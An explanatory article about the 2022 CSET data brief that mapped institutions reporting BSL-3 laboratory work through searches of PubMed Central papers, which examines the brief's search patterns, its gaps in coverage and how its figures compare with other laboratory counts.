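# The 2022 CSET report that mapped biosafety level 3 laboratories through scientific publications

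## What a BSL-3 laboratory is and what the report set out to do

*Mapping Biosafety Level-3 Laboratories by Publications* is a short report on where scientists work with dangerous airborne pathogens. Caroline Schuerger, Sara Abdulla and Anna Puglisi published it in August 2022 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They searched about two million English-language biomedical papers from 2006 to 2021 for experiments done in a biosafety level 3 (BSL-3) laboratory, the second-strictest of four grades, and noted which institution the laboratory belonged to. They relied on publications because nobody had a full list of such laboratories. They found institutions in 58 countries and territories, with 148 in the United States, 69 in China and no more than 18 in any other.

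### The four biosafety levels

Containment is the combination of building design and working practices that keeps a pathogen away from the people who study it and from everybody outside. Laboratories in the United States grade it in four biosafety levels, which they take from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish this handbook, which first came out in 1984. It is advisory, not a regulation, and institutions use it when they write their own policies. The table below follows the summary of the definitions in *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

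| Level | Agents | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood agents that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults | Lab coat, gloves and eye protection; work on an open bench |
| BSL-2 | Moderate-risk agents that may cause disease if a worker inhales or swallows them or gets them on the skin | As above, plus a safety cabinet for any step that splashes or creates aerosols |
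| BSL-3 | Agents that may spread through the air and cause potentially lethal disease | As above, but all work takes place in a safety cabinet, and staff may need respirators |
| BSL-4 | Agents with a high risk of airborne spread that may cause life-threatening disease with no vaccine or treatment | As above, plus an airtight laboratory, filtered exhaust air and, in many cases, full-body suits |

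Each level keeps the precautions of the one below and adds to them, but their main purpose changes at BSL-3. According to Zoppè (2022), *High-level biocontainment laboratories*, an opinion article by an Italian biologist, the design of a BSL-2 laboratory does more to protect the cultures from the researchers than the reverse. The aim at BSL-3 is to protect the researchers and the outside world from the cultures.

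People catch tuberculosis, for example, by breathing in the bacterium, and LabCE, which runs courses for laboratory staff, lists growing and handling tuberculosis cultures as BSL-3 work. The first barrier in a BSL-3 laboratory is the biological safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure in which the worker opens tubes and handles live material. A controlled stream of air separates the inside of the cabinet from the room, and the outgoing air passes through a high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filter.

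The room is the second barrier. Staff enter through two sets of doors that cannot be open at the same time. Ventilation keeps the air pressure inside lower than outside, so if a seal fails, air flows in rather than out. Solid waste leaves through an autoclave, a steam sterilizer with one door on the laboratory side and another on the clean side. Liquid waste runs through sealed pipes. Zoppè adds that staff receive special training with regular rehearsals, wear double gloves, face masks and shoe covers, and log all material that goes in or out and the hours each person spends inside.

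Most research on pathogens does not need a BSL-3 laboratory. Scientists can learn a great deal at BSL-2 from inactivated microbes, or from a harmless virus that carries a few genes of a dangerous one. According to Zoppè, researchers usually need BSL-3 later, when they want to know whether a possible treatment works against the live, fully infectious agent. Work in a BSL-3 laboratory is therefore often a step toward a drug or vaccine, and it also involves growing the real pathogen.

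### Why the pathogen does not settle the level

Pathogens are classified into four risk groups, which are easily confused with the four laboratory biosafety levels because the numbers match. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definitions. Risk Group 1 agents do not cause disease in healthy adults. Risk Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and can often be prevented or treated. Risk Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease for which prevention or treatment may exist, and they pose a high risk to the infected person but a low risk to the community. Risk Group 4 agents are likely to cause serious or lethal disease for which there is usually no remedy, and they pose a high risk to both the infected person and the community.

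A Group 3 agent does not automatically belong in a BSL-3 laboratory. The World Health Organization (WHO) *Laboratory Biosafety Manual, Fourth Edition* (2020) calls a direct correspondence between the two a "misconception" in its foreword, and says that earlier editions encouraged it by describing agents and laboratories in paired terms.

WHO defines risk as a combination of the likelihood of an accident and the severity of the harm that would follow, and a risk group captures only part of that. A sealed vial of blood that contains Ebola virus endangers nobody until someone comes into contact with the blood. The likelihood of an accident depends on how people handle the agent. Spinning or blending a sample throws droplets into the air, needles pierce gloves, and inexperienced staff make more mistakes. WHO also rates work on an agent as riskier where the disease does not normally occur, because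 the people around the laboratory are more likely to be susceptible and an infected worker could start an outbreak.

The virus that causes COVID-19 shows how much the two scales can differ. WHO (2021) notes that people run rapid tests for it outside any laboratory but use stricter control measures to isolate the live virus. In *The Approved List of biological agents* (2021), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), put the virus in the third of its four hazard groups but allowed some work with it at the second containment level. The virus is now in Hazard Group 2 in the list's sixth edition, in force since March 2026.

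Regulators have drawn different conclusions from this. WHO stopped organizing its manual around numbered levels and now sets out core requirements for every laboratory, heightened control measures for work that the core requirements cannot make acceptably safe, and maximum containment measures for the most dangerous work. The American agencies kept the four levels but ask laboratories to choose among them by assessing each planned procedure. NIH has begun to rethink the American framework. Its goal for 2025 and 2026 was a revised version that addresses current risks, according to *National Institute of Health Launches Biosafety Modernization Initiative*, from the association of U.S. public health laboratories (APHL).

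Some work on Group 3 pathogens can properly be done below BSL-3, so papers about these pathogens don't give a reliable count of BSL-3 laboratories. Schuerger and colleagues looked instead for papers whose authors reported the containment they had used.

### BSL-3+ and the national names

Some BSL-3 laboratories describe themselves as "BSL-3+", "BSL-3 enhanced" or "BSL-3 plus". They have extra safety or security measures for research that seems too risky for ordinary BSL-3 but not risky enough for BSL-4. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* located 57 laboratories that use such a label, 21 of them in Europe and 19 in North America. Their most common subject of study is highly pathogenic bird flu. Scientists have also used such laboratories to reconstruct the 1918 pandemic influenza virus and to make potential pandemic pathogens more virulent or more transmissible.

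The additional measures in a BSL-3+ laboratory vary from place to place. They typically include a compulsory shower on the way out, better respirators, treatment of waste water, tighter access control and filters on the air that leaves the building. No international guidance defines the category, national guidance is scarce, and the King's researchers found little or no research on whether these measures make the riskier work safe enough. King's lists HEPA filters on exhaust air among the enhancements, but Garbuglia and colleagues include HEPA filtration in their description of a standard BSL-3 laboratory, so one institution may classify a laboratory as BSL-3+ that another would classify as BSL-3. Schuerger and colleagues did not count BSL-3+ laboratories separately.

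Ordinary BSL-3 has several other names. British regulators use "containment level" for biosafety level and "hazard group" for risk group. HSE's official guidance, *Safe deliberate work with biological agents*, requires the containment level to match both the agent's hazard group and the risks of the work. This ties the laboratory to the pathogen more closely than WHO now does. Work done at BSL-3 in the United States would normally be done in a Containment Level 3 laboratory in Britain.

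Australia uses "physical containment" levels, from PC1 to PC4, officially described in *Containment facility requirements* from the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator (OGTR). OGTR certifies only facilities that hold genetically modified organisms. Its *Guidance for certification of a PC3 facility* (2022) limits PC3 facilities to modified organisms no higher than Risk Group 3, and the office typically inspects a facility before deciding whether to certify it. A laboratory that grows only unmodified tuberculosis bacteria needs no OGTR certificate, so even a complete register of Australian PC3 certificates would omit some high-containment laboratories.

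Another old name is "P3". The P stood for physical containment, and American scientists numbered their laboratories P-1 to P-4 before "biosafety level" became the standard term. P3 and the other names refer to roughly the same kind of laboratory, though national requirements differ in detail. The variety of names affects a study that finds laboratories by the words scientists use for them.

### The dilemma behind the brief

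Schuerger and colleagues open with what they call a dilemma for scientists and policymakers. Research on pathogens helps to produce vaccines and therapies, explains how microbes interact with their hosts, and may prevent future pandemics. It can also lead to accidents, which are the concern of biosafety, or to theft and deliberate misuse, which are the concern of biosecurity. They also worry that fear alone of an accident or misuse may push governments into rules that "thwart discovery rather than protect society".

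The danger of accidents is well documented. Garbuglia and colleagues recount six escapes of the SARS virus from high-containment laboratories in 2003. Five were from BSL-3 laboratories, one from a laboratory in Singapore and four from a single laboratory in China. In Singapore, SARS virus had contaminated a sample of West Nile virus, and the recorded failings included poor training, bad record-keeping and faulty equipment. The same review cites a study of the years 2000 to 2021 that found 309 infections and escapes across all kinds of laboratories, eight of them fatal, and traced 69.3 percent of the 309 to procedural errors by staff. These counts are probably too low, because there is no general duty to report such events.

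It is harder to judge how much weight the fear of excessive rules deserves. Schuerger and colleagues give no example of a rule that blocked useful work. WHO lends the worry some support. It holds that the only way to eliminate the risk is not to do the work, and that the benefits for health care and health security justify some risk. It also argues that matching precautions to the actual task, instead of to the pathogen's group, makes better use of scarce money. Zoppè, by contrast, calls for less of the most dangerous research and more openness about the rest, although one of the article's two peer reviewers withheld approval.

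Schuerger and colleagues set out to find where BSL-3 research happens, not to settle that argument. They thought a full picture would help governments with both "facilitating and regulating" the research. This is sensible, because a count of accidents means little without knowing how many laboratories could have had them, and a government can hardly foresee what a new rule would cost without knowing who would have to follow it. A map of institutions is only a beginning on either problem, since it doesn't show how well each laboratory is run or how much dangerous work it does. The researchers present the study as a first step, and note that U.S. rules leave some BSL-3 laboratories unregistered with the government.

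The report's task fits the work of CSET, which belongs to Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service and offers decision-makers "data-driven analysis" of what new technologies mean for security. In 2022 Schuerger was a biotechnology research fellow there, Abdulla was a data research analyst, and Puglisi was a senior fellow and the director of the biotechnology programs. The report is a "data brief," a standard CSET format for a compact study built around a body of data. CSET has also used the format for an analysis of Chinese robotics patents and, in 2024, for an analysis of more than 100,000 papers by authors with ties to the U.S. Department of Defense. The BSL-3 brief has ten pages of text and charts, followed by a table of locations.

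Schuerger and colleagues give special thanks to two outside readers, Alison Young and Norm Kahn, for "comprehensive reviews". In 2015, Young and Nick Penzenstadler had published "Biolabs in Your Backyard", a USA Today investigation of high-containment laboratories in the United States. The report cites it among earlier attempts to locate such laboratories. Those attempts had mostly begun with institutions the investigators already knew about, so a search of the scientific literature could find others they had missed.

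## How the report found laboratories in published papers

Scientists who grow a dangerous pathogen often state in the methods section of their paper what kind of laboratory they used and whose it was. Schuerger and colleagues built their count from such statements. They collected about two million papers, searched them for two text patterns, and looked in the matching papers for the institution whose laboratory was used. Then they checked each paper's methods and assigned each institution to a country or territory. They counted each institution once, regardless of how many papers it published or how many BSL-3 laboratories it had.

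### The two million papers

The papers came from PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text biomedical papers run by the U.S. National Library of Medicine. Schuerger and colleagues searched the titles, abstracts and body text of English-language articles published from 2006 to 2021. They needed the full text because abstracts often leave out the containment level.

Two million articles is only about a quarter of the archive. PubMed Central's *About PMC* lists a total of 7.4 million for fiscal year 2021 and 8.4 million for 2022, though some are centuries old. Anyone can read the whole archive, but the library allows bulk downloads for text mining only from certain collections. Schuerger and colleagues used two of these. The *PMC Open Access Subset* contains articles and preprints under Creative Commons or similar licenses, and the *PMC Author Manuscript Dataset* contains manuscripts that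 entered the archive under the public access policies of NIH and other funders.

In late 2020, the open-access collection had more than 2.75 million articles and the manuscript collection had more than 650,000, with some papers in both, according to PubMed Central's *Text Mining Collections*. The limits on language and date presumably explain part of the drop to two million, but Schuerger and colleagues do not explain the rest.

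The manuscript collection is skewed toward research with American funding. If an NIH-funded team publishes in a subscription journal, its manuscript still reaches PubMed Central, but a French or Chinese team's manuscript may not, unless its funder has a similar policy. Some of the difference between the United States and other countries could therefore come from the way papers enter the archive.

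### The two search patterns

Authors write "BSL-3" in many ways, so Schuerger and colleagues searched with regular expressions, which are formulas that each describe a whole set of possible strings. They printed two of them in a footnote:

`bio(logic|logical)*[\s-]+safety[\s-]+level`

`BSL[\s-]*3`

The Python documentation's *Regular expression HOWTO* explains most of the symbols. Square brackets match any one of the characters inside them, and `\s` matches a space or other blank, so `[\s-]` matches a blank or a hyphen. A plus sign means the preceding item must occur at least once, and an asterisk means it may occur any number of times, including none. The vertical bar separates alternatives. The search also ignored capitalization.

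The shorter formula, the "BSL" pattern, therefore matches the letters BSL and the digit 3 with or without blanks or hyphens between them. The longer one, the "safety level" pattern, matches "bio", "biologic" or "biological", then at least one blank or hyphen, then "safety level". Applied exactly as printed, the two give these results:

| Text in a paper | "Safety level" pattern | "BSL" pattern | Does the search retrieve the paper? |
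|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-3 | No match | Match | Yes |
| BSL3 | No match | Match | Yes |
| ABSL-3 (BSL-3 work with animals) | No match | Match | Yes |
| bio-safety level 3 | Match | No match | Yes |
| biological safety level 2 | Match | No match | Yes, although the level is wrong |
| biosafety level 3 | No match | No match | No |
| containment level 3 | No match | No match | No |
| P3 | No match | No match | No |

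Surprisingly, the search does not match "biosafety level 3", the standard American term, because the "safety level" pattern requires a space or hyphen after "bio". A paper that uses this term is retrieved only if it also contains "BSL-3" or another matching phrase. The brief's own title, which contains "Biosafety Level-3", would not match either pattern.

This error may be only in the footnote, since the code that Schuerger and colleagues ran may differ from what they printed. They write in the footnote that some authors use "biological safety level" rather than "biosafety level", so they clearly meant to find both. Changing the first plus sign to an asterisk would make the printed pattern match both terms.

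If the search was run as printed, it would still have found many papers, because authors who discuss containment at length usually abbreviate the level. *Significance of High-Containment Biological Laboratories Performing Work During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Yeh, Tabynov and colleagues, 2021) has "Biosafety Level-3" in its subtitle and "biosafety level (BSL)-3" at the start of its abstract. Neither phrase matches, but the paper later uses "BSL-3" repeatedly. The search would have been most likely to miss papers that mention the level only once, in full, in a sentence about methods, as an ordinary report of an experiment may well do.

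The "safety level" pattern also has no number in it, so it retrieves papers about level 2 or level 4. This is a smaller problem than missing a relevant paper, because a person read the results afterward and could remove irrelevant papers but couldn't recover ones the search had missed.

The search also misses some papers because countries use different terms. British scientists write "containment level 3", and LIMSWiki's *Biosafety level* notes that Canada uses the same term. Their papers match only if they also include the American term, "biosafety level 3", perhaps for foreign readers.

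### From a matching paper to an institution

A paper can mention BSL-3 without reporting work done in a BSL-3 laboratory. It may be a review, or a study whose authors explain that they used a harmless substitute to avoid needing such a laboratory. So Schuerger and colleagues looked in each matching paper for a sign of whose laboratory had done the work, then checked the paper's methods to confirm that the work was done in a BSL-3 laboratory.

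*Characterization of inner capsid σA protein as a virulence factor* (2026), a paper on a bat-borne virus, has the kind of statement CSET needed, though for BSL-2 rather than BSL-3. According to one sentence in its methods section, all the experiments took place in the BSL-2 facility at Tokyo University of Agriculture and Technology and at Hokkaido University's institute for zoonosis control.

The employers listed at the top of a paper would not reliably show where the work was done, because scientists often work in other people's laboratories. The United States, for instance, has several regional biosafety centers where visiting researchers can do BSL-3 work, and a visitor's own university may have no BSL-3 laboratory.

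The whole procedure relies on what authors report about themselves. Schuerger and colleagues did not visit the laboratories or ask the institutions to confirm the findings. They do not say how many papers matched, how many passed the check, or how often the host was unclear. They give totals for each location but no full list of institutions, so readers cannot repeat the check.

### Why they preferred precision to recall

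A search can return irrelevant results or miss relevant ones, and specialists in information retrieval measure these failures separately. Precision is the fraction of retrieved documents that are relevant, as defined in a University of Cambridge lecture. Here it is the share of identified institutions that have a BSL-3 laboratory. Recall is the share of all institutions with a BSL-3 laboratory that the search identifies.

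If 200 institutions have such a laboratory and a search returns 50 names, 48 of them correct, the search's precision is 48 out of 50, or 96 percent. Its recall is 48 out of 200, or 24 percent. Stricter checks tend to raise precision and lower recall because they remove doubtful cases, some of which are genuine.

Schuerger and colleagues favored precision over recall. They expected to miss some references to BSL-3 laboratories even within PubMed Central, but had "high confidence" in each identification they made. They don't argue for the choice at length, but it suits the problem. Readers can check precision by reading the papers, but nobody can calculate recall without a complete list of laboratories, and the lack of such a list prompted the study. If nearly every entry is right, the total also works as a minimum for the number of institutions that had a BSL-3 laboratory, whereas a total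 full of false entries could be too high or too low.

The count of laboratories is a minimum for the whole period, not for any one date, because a paper from 2008 shows only that a laboratory existed around then. Some have since closed. The National Academies' *Developing Norms for the Provision of Biological Laboratories in Low-Resource Contexts* (2019) lists a research institute in Bangladesh that decommissioned its BSL-3 laboratory in 2016 and then began building another.

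Low recall would do little harm to comparisons if the search missed institutions at random. But an institution needs only one successful match to be counted, so those that publish a lot have more chances. A simple model, which is not in the brief, shows how much this matters. Let *q* be the probability that the search catches any one relevant paper, and *n* the number of such papers an institution has published. The search misses all of them with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so it finds the institution with probability

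1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 0.3, an invented figure, the results are:

| Relevant papers published | Chance of finding the institution |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 97% |

If two countries each had 100 BSL-3 institutions, but each institution had published five relevant papers in the first country and only one in the second, the search would find about 83 institutions in the first and 30 in the second. A map of the results would show a large difference in the number of institutions, even though both countries have the same number.

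The model assumes that each paper has an independent chance of being found, so it overestimates the chance of finding a laboratory. Colleagues tend to reuse the same wording. If a laboratory's staff always write "containment level 3", a search that doesn't cover that term is likely to miss their fiftieth paper as well as their first. The value of *q* also varies between countries because of differences in vocabulary, language and funders' rules on open access.

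### Laboratories that publish little or nothing

Schuerger and colleagues acknowledge that their search missed some laboratories. They could not find those that do not publish or whose papers are outside PubMed Central. They excluded papers in languages other than English, though they were conducting a further study of institutions that publish in Chinese. They also missed researchers who work on BSL-3 pathogens but do not report the containment they used.

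Journals could reduce the number of papers with missing containment details by adopting a reporting standard called MIHCLE, short for "Minimum Information about a High Containment Laboratory Experiment". *Measures to strengthen international biosafety and biosecurity practices* (Decroly, Berche and colleagues, 2026) urges them to do so. The standard applies to BSL-3 and BSL-4, and its ten sections cover the type of work and the safety practices, among other things. Journals did not yet require it in March 2026. If they did, a later search could use a standard form instead of guessing at authors' phrasing.

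Better reporting in papers would not reveal laboratories that don't publish. Many of these are reference laboratories, which confirm diagnoses and support disease surveillance, or clinical diagnostic laboratories, which test patient samples. Their staff may handle dangerous cultures every day but have little reason to write papers about the work.

Schuerger and colleagues give several examples, most of them supported by foreign aid. The U.S. Agency for International Development supported BSL-3 laboratories in Kyrgyzstan and Zambia that diagnose and track tuberculosis and train laboratory workers. The U.S. Defense Threat Reduction Agency helped establish laboratories in Georgia and Kazakhstan. The World Bank funded reference laboratories to support the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency. That program launched regional laboratories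 in Ethiopia and Zambia in 2019 for work on tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria. Africa CDC's Pathogen Genomics Initiative is also building BSL-3 capacity for diagnosis and surveillance rather than basic research.

An earlier National Academies list of laboratories in poorer countries, which Schuerger and colleagues cite, gives an idea of how much is missing from their brief. The list includes a BSL-3 reference laboratory in Kyrgyzstan, five BSL-3 laboratories in Ethiopia, and a central laboratory in Georgia on which the U.S. government spent $100 million. The brief's results omit all three countries, as well as 20 other countries and territories where the Academies list an operating BSL-3 laboratory, including Nigeria, with ten, and Tanzania, with seven. In Zambia, the Academies list six laboratories, four of them in shipping containers, while Schuerger and colleagues found two institutions.

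The Academies' list is rough, with many question marks, and its compilers counted laboratories rather than institutions. Even so, a country's absence from the brief is weak evidence that it has no BSL-3 laboratory.

Reference and research laboratories also overlap. The American-funded laboratory in Kazakhstan is the country's leading diagnostic center, but Yeh and colleagues report in an open-access paper in PubMed Central that scientists there also tested COVID-19 vaccine candidates on animals. Schuerger and colleagues found one institution in Kazakhstan, which they don't name, and it could be this one. In Haiti they found only GHESKIO, a center for research and diagnosis with ties to Weill Cornell Medicine in New York. The National Academies also list BSL-3 laboratories in Haiti at the national public health laboratory and at a University of Florida research center. A diagnostic laboratory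 can therefore be counted if its staff also publish research in English.

### What the search can find that a survey cannot

Schuerger and colleagues defend the method by comparing it with the earlier studies of known institutions, whose results they call "ad hoc". Surveys miss laboratories that nobody has thought to contact and institutions that decline to answer. A search of publications requires neither a prior list nor cooperation, so it can find little-known institutions whose work matters just as much for biosafety and biosecurity.

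This argument is good for a little-known institution that publishes regularly but weaker for one with a single paper, which the search could easily miss. Still, Schuerger and colleagues found one institution reporting BSL-3 work in at least one country, Nepal, where the National Academies had known of no BSL-3 laboratory in 2019. The Academies had listed only a BSL-2 veterinary laboratory there, but the BSL-3 laboratory may have opened after they made their list.

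## How many institutions the report found and how that compares with other counts

In 23 locations, including Nepal, Schuerger and colleagues found only one institution that had reported BSL-3 work. Only eight locations had more than ten such institutions. The table lists those eight, along with Britain and Russia, whose figures are surprisingly low.

| Location | Institutions | Share of all 435 found |
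|---|---|---|
| United States | 148 | 34% |
| China | 69 | 16% |
| India | 18 | 4% |
| Germany | 17 | 4% |
| Spain | 17 | 4% |
| France | 14 | 3% |
| Japan | 12 | 3% |
| South Korea | 12 | 3% |
| Britain | 5 | 1% |
| Russia | 4 | 1% |

The brief has no world total. The entries in its appendix add up to 431 institutions in 57 locations, but the appendix omits Russia, whose four institutions appear only in the text. With Russia, the total is 435 institutions in 58 locations. The omission looks like a mistake, because Schuerger and colleagues count 58 locations, and their breakdown of locations by size adds up to 58 only with Russia included.

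The United States and China together have 217 of the 435 institutions, just under half. The regional figures below are also sums of the appendix entries, so they leave out Russia.

| Region | Locations | Institutions | Largest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 4 | 157 | United States, 148 |
| Asia | 18 | 137 | China, 69 |
| Europe | 18 | 102 | Germany and Spain, 17 each |
| Africa | 11 | 20 | South Africa, 7 |
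| South America | 5 | 12 | Brazil, 5 |
| Oceania | 1 | 3 | Australia, 3 |

Europe has about a quarter of the institutions, with or without Russia. They are spread much more evenly across countries than those in North America, where 94 percent are in the United States, or in Asia, where half are in China.

### Why the United States comes first

Schuerger and colleagues attribute the American lead mainly to the rules on federal grants. Scientists who receive these grants must publish their findings, and often their data and detailed methods. Federal policies also require open access to the papers.

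This explains why American laboratories are easy to find, but not why there are so many. If it is right, the count partly measures how open countries are about their laboratories.

There is also good evidence that the United States built many laboratories. The National Academies' *United States High-Containment Biological Labs and Regulations* (2012) describes steady growth since 2001, the year of the anthrax attacks. The federal health department helped pay for 13 regional BSL-3 laboratories, one of which was still under construction in 2011. It also funds a network with more than 140 reference laboratories that can work at BSL-3, a few of them abroad. *Oversight Without Obstruction*, a 2008 article on the expansion, cites a GAO finding that most state governments had some BSL-3 capacity, at least for diagnosis.

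Schuerger and colleagues do not mention this building program, which explains a large number of laboratories more directly than grant rules do. The program also suggests that 148 is well below the true number of American institutions with such laboratories, because state public health laboratories do mostly diagnostic work and many probably never publish a paper that the search could find.

### China and Russia

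China, by contrast, may have so many BSL-3 institutions because it set out to build them. Schuerger and colleagues point to national plans that made biotechnology a priority, including a science plan for 2006 to 2020 and the 13th Five-Year Plan for science and technology. The plans called for more research funding and new innovation hubs, and infectious disease was one of the government's priorities.

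The brief explains the American figure by how visible the laboratories are and the Chinese figure by how many the government wanted, which makes the two hard to compare. The search excluded papers in Chinese, and Chinese scientists do not work under American grant rules, so it probably missed Chinese research institutions that it would have found in the United States. The American figure is 2.1 times the Chinese one, but the real ratio could be quite different. For China to have as many institutions as the United States, the search would have to have missed 79 more in China. The brief does not rule that out, though the scale of American laboratory construction makes it less likely.

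The two countries also differ in the kinds of institution the report found. The American ones are a mix of federal research centers, universities and companies spread across the country. The Chinese ones are mainly under state control and include military hospitals and State Key Laboratories, which are part of the government's research system. The rest are mostly research universities with close ties to the central government, and they often publish BSL-3 work with the other two groups. Schuerger and colleagues think this difference reflects a decentralized research system in the United States and a centralized one in China.

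That is plausible, but the report gives no numbers for each type, and its search may have exaggerated the contrast. Leading Chinese universities have good reason to publish in English-language journals, while a provincial disease control center or a vaccine company may publish in Chinese or not at all. A search of English papers would then find the elite state institutions and miss the others, making the Chinese system look more uniform than it is.

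Russia's four institutions are all federal research centers. Schuerger and colleagues list several possible reasons for the low number:

- Russian scientists may have a different threshold for publishing in this field.
- They may prefer to publish in Russian.
- Some of the work may be secret or military.
- Russia may really have few such institutions, after a reorganization of its science and a fall in the number of scientists.

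Any of these reasons could explain the figure of four, but all except the last are reasons an outsider might miss laboratories that exist. A search of Russian-language journals would test the second reason. If it also found little, the cause could still be either secrecy or a real shortage, because searching publications can't distinguish between them.

### Britain's five institutions

The British figure is the easiest to check, because the government has published its own. *High-Containment Laboratories* (Davison and Lentzos, 2012), a British case study for a National Academies project, reproduces data from the regulator, HSE. In December 2007, 347 British organizations had BSL-3 laboratories, of which 202 were government bodies, 98 were private, 40 were universities and seven belonged to the research councils, which are public funding agencies. An organization here means an employer, so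 the University of Oxford counts once no matter how many laboratories it has. Schuerger and colleagues mean nearly the same thing by an institution, and the years they searched include 2007.

HSE went through its records to produce these figures because Parliament's Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills asked for them. In its *Sixth Report*, published in 2008, the committee complained that details of British high-containment laboratories were hard to get, largely for reasons of national security.

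In April 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that 204 organizations, at 221 premises, had notified HSE of laboratories at Containment Level 3, according to Parallel Parliament's *Laboratories* (2025). The drop from 347 may come partly from a change in how HSE counts.

Schuerger and colleagues found five institutions, equal to 1.4 percent of the 2007 total of 347. The comparison is a little unfair because many of those laboratories had no reason to publish research. The National Health Service alone ran 170 BSL-3 laboratories, mainly for diagnosis. Universities are a better comparison. Even if all five institutions were universities, the search missed 35 of the 40 that had a BSL-3 laboratory in 2007. Some of the 35 may have published nothing from their laboratories, but it seems unlikely that most published nothing in 15 years.

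Britain's low count is probably due in large part to vocabulary, since the search did not cover the British term "containment level 3". Language cannot be the reason, as British scientists publish in English. Canada and Australia also have their own terms, and their counts are low too, at seven and three. The three countries together have 15 institutions in the brief, two fewer than Spain.

This evidence is only circumstantial. Canada and Australia have smaller populations than Spain, and open-access rules may also affect the figures. An easy test would be to run the search again with "containment level 3", "CL3" and "PC3" added and see how much the three figures rise.

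Schuerger and colleagues do not comment on the British number, but they write that individual European countries have few BSL-3 institutions. This is untrue of Britain and may be untrue of others. The select committee noted that Switzerland listed every approved project with dangerous pathogens in a public online database, so it might be possible to check the brief's count of three Swiss institutions in a similar way.

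The figures look closer for India. Patil, Sahay and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for evaluating biosafety and biosecurity*, describe a national network of 22 BSL-3 laboratories, against 18 institutions in the brief. This doesn't show that the search found nearly all of India's laboratories, because the network includes only those chosen and trained to test samples during outbreaks. The number of Indian laboratories has also grown quickly, and some in the network may be newer than the brief.

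### Do European and African countries share laboratories?

Schuerger and colleagues suggest that large institutions in Europe and Africa act as regional hubs. Scientists in neighboring countries may use these laboratories instead of building their own, which would explain why many countries have only a few. They cite Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, which works with several European institutions and with a WHO tuberculosis reference laboratory in Uganda.

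Scientists do share high-containment laboratories, but the evidence that this keeps national counts down is weak. Schuerger and colleagues infer frequent collaboration from the gap between the small national counts and the large European total. Eighteen countries with a handful of institutions each would produce the same gap even if they never worked together. The United States also weakens the idea because it has regional centers built for visiting researchers and still has by far the highest count, as the brief acknowledges. Britain has a low figure in the brief despite its hundreds of organizations, so a low figure does not necessarily mean that a European country has few laboratories.

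Garbuglia and colleagues cite 34 African countries that report at least one BSL-3 laboratory, about three times the 11 in the brief. Schuerger and colleagues note in the brief that where many BSL-3 pathogens are endemic, including parts of Africa and Central Asia, most of the resources may go to reference and diagnostic laboratories. These laboratories seldom publish, so a search of publications could miss them.

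### Institutions, laboratories and registrations

Other researchers have published much larger numbers, but most of them counted laboratories rather than institutions. An institution can have one BSL-3 laboratory or dozens. Davison and Lentzos put the British total at about 600 laboratories, including 60 at one research institute and a combined 84 at two universities.

The word "laboratory" is also imprecise, because it can mean a room, a suite of rooms or a scientist's research group. Schuerger and colleagues note that several laboratories may share one biosafety facility and that a laboratory can move to another institution, so it is easy to count the same space twice. British operators do not have to tell HSE how their premises divide into laboratories, which is why the 2025 answer to the House of Lords counted only premises and organizations.

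American figures often rely on a third unit, registration. Anyone in the United States who holds a select agent, a pathogen or toxin on a government list, must register with the Select Agent Program. A registered organization, called an entity, can have several laboratories. According to The Scientist, a magazine for biologists, GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) reported 1,362 BSL-3 laboratories registered with the CDC in 2008. Schuerger and colleagues cite this figure as "over 1,300" and compare it with their own 148.

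The two counts cover different groups, so dividing one by the other, which gives about nine, does not show how many BSL-3 laboratories an American institution has on average. GAO's figure includes laboratories that never publish but excludes those that work only with pathogens not on the list. Schuerger and colleagues included any institution that reported BSL-3 work, whatever the pathogen.

The National Academies give a later figure of 1,495 registered laboratories in 2010, but call it only a rough guide to the number of BSL-3 laboratories. The select agent list omits some pathogens, some select agents can be handled at BSL-2, and some registered laboratories are outside the United States.

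The 2015 USA Today investigation found more than 200 BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories in the United States, far fewer than the number registered for select agents alone. The journalists may have missed most of the laboratories, but more probably they counted all the rooms at one site as a single laboratory. In that case, their figure is more comparable to the 148 institutions than to GAO's 1,362, although Schuerger and colleagues describe the USA Today figure as a count of individual laboratories.

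The *Global BioLabs Report 2023* from King's College London covers only laboratories above the ordinary BSL-3 level. Besides its 57 BSL-3+ laboratories, it counts 51 BSL-4 laboratories in 27 countries, as Medical Brief's *More than 100 labs studying deadly viruses, mapping project finds* reports. The 57 laboratories are unrelated to the 57 locations in the CSET appendix, although *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases*, a later risk analysis, compares the two kinds of figure.

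The broadest count comes from a 2025 study by Muluneh, Moa and colleagues, "Mapping Biosafety Level 3 (BSL-3) and BSL-4 Laboratories". Garbuglia and colleagues report that it found 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries, 47.1 percent of them in the United States. They do not explain how the study identified the laboratories or what it counted as one laboratory.

| Count | What it covers | Number |
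|---|---|---|
| Schuerger and colleagues | Institutions that reported BSL-3 work in English, 2006–2021 | 435 worldwide, 148 in the United States |
| GAO | BSL-3 laboratories registered with the CDC, 2008 | 1,362 |
| National Academies | All laboratories registered with the Select Agent Program through the CDC, 2010 | 1,495 |
| USA Today | BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories in the United States, 2015 | More than 200 |
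| King's College London | BSL-3+ laboratories worldwide, 2023 | 57 |
| Muluneh and colleagues | BSL-3 laboratories worldwide, 2025 | 3,515 |
| Davison and Lentzos | British organizations with a BSL-3 laboratory, 2007 | 347 |

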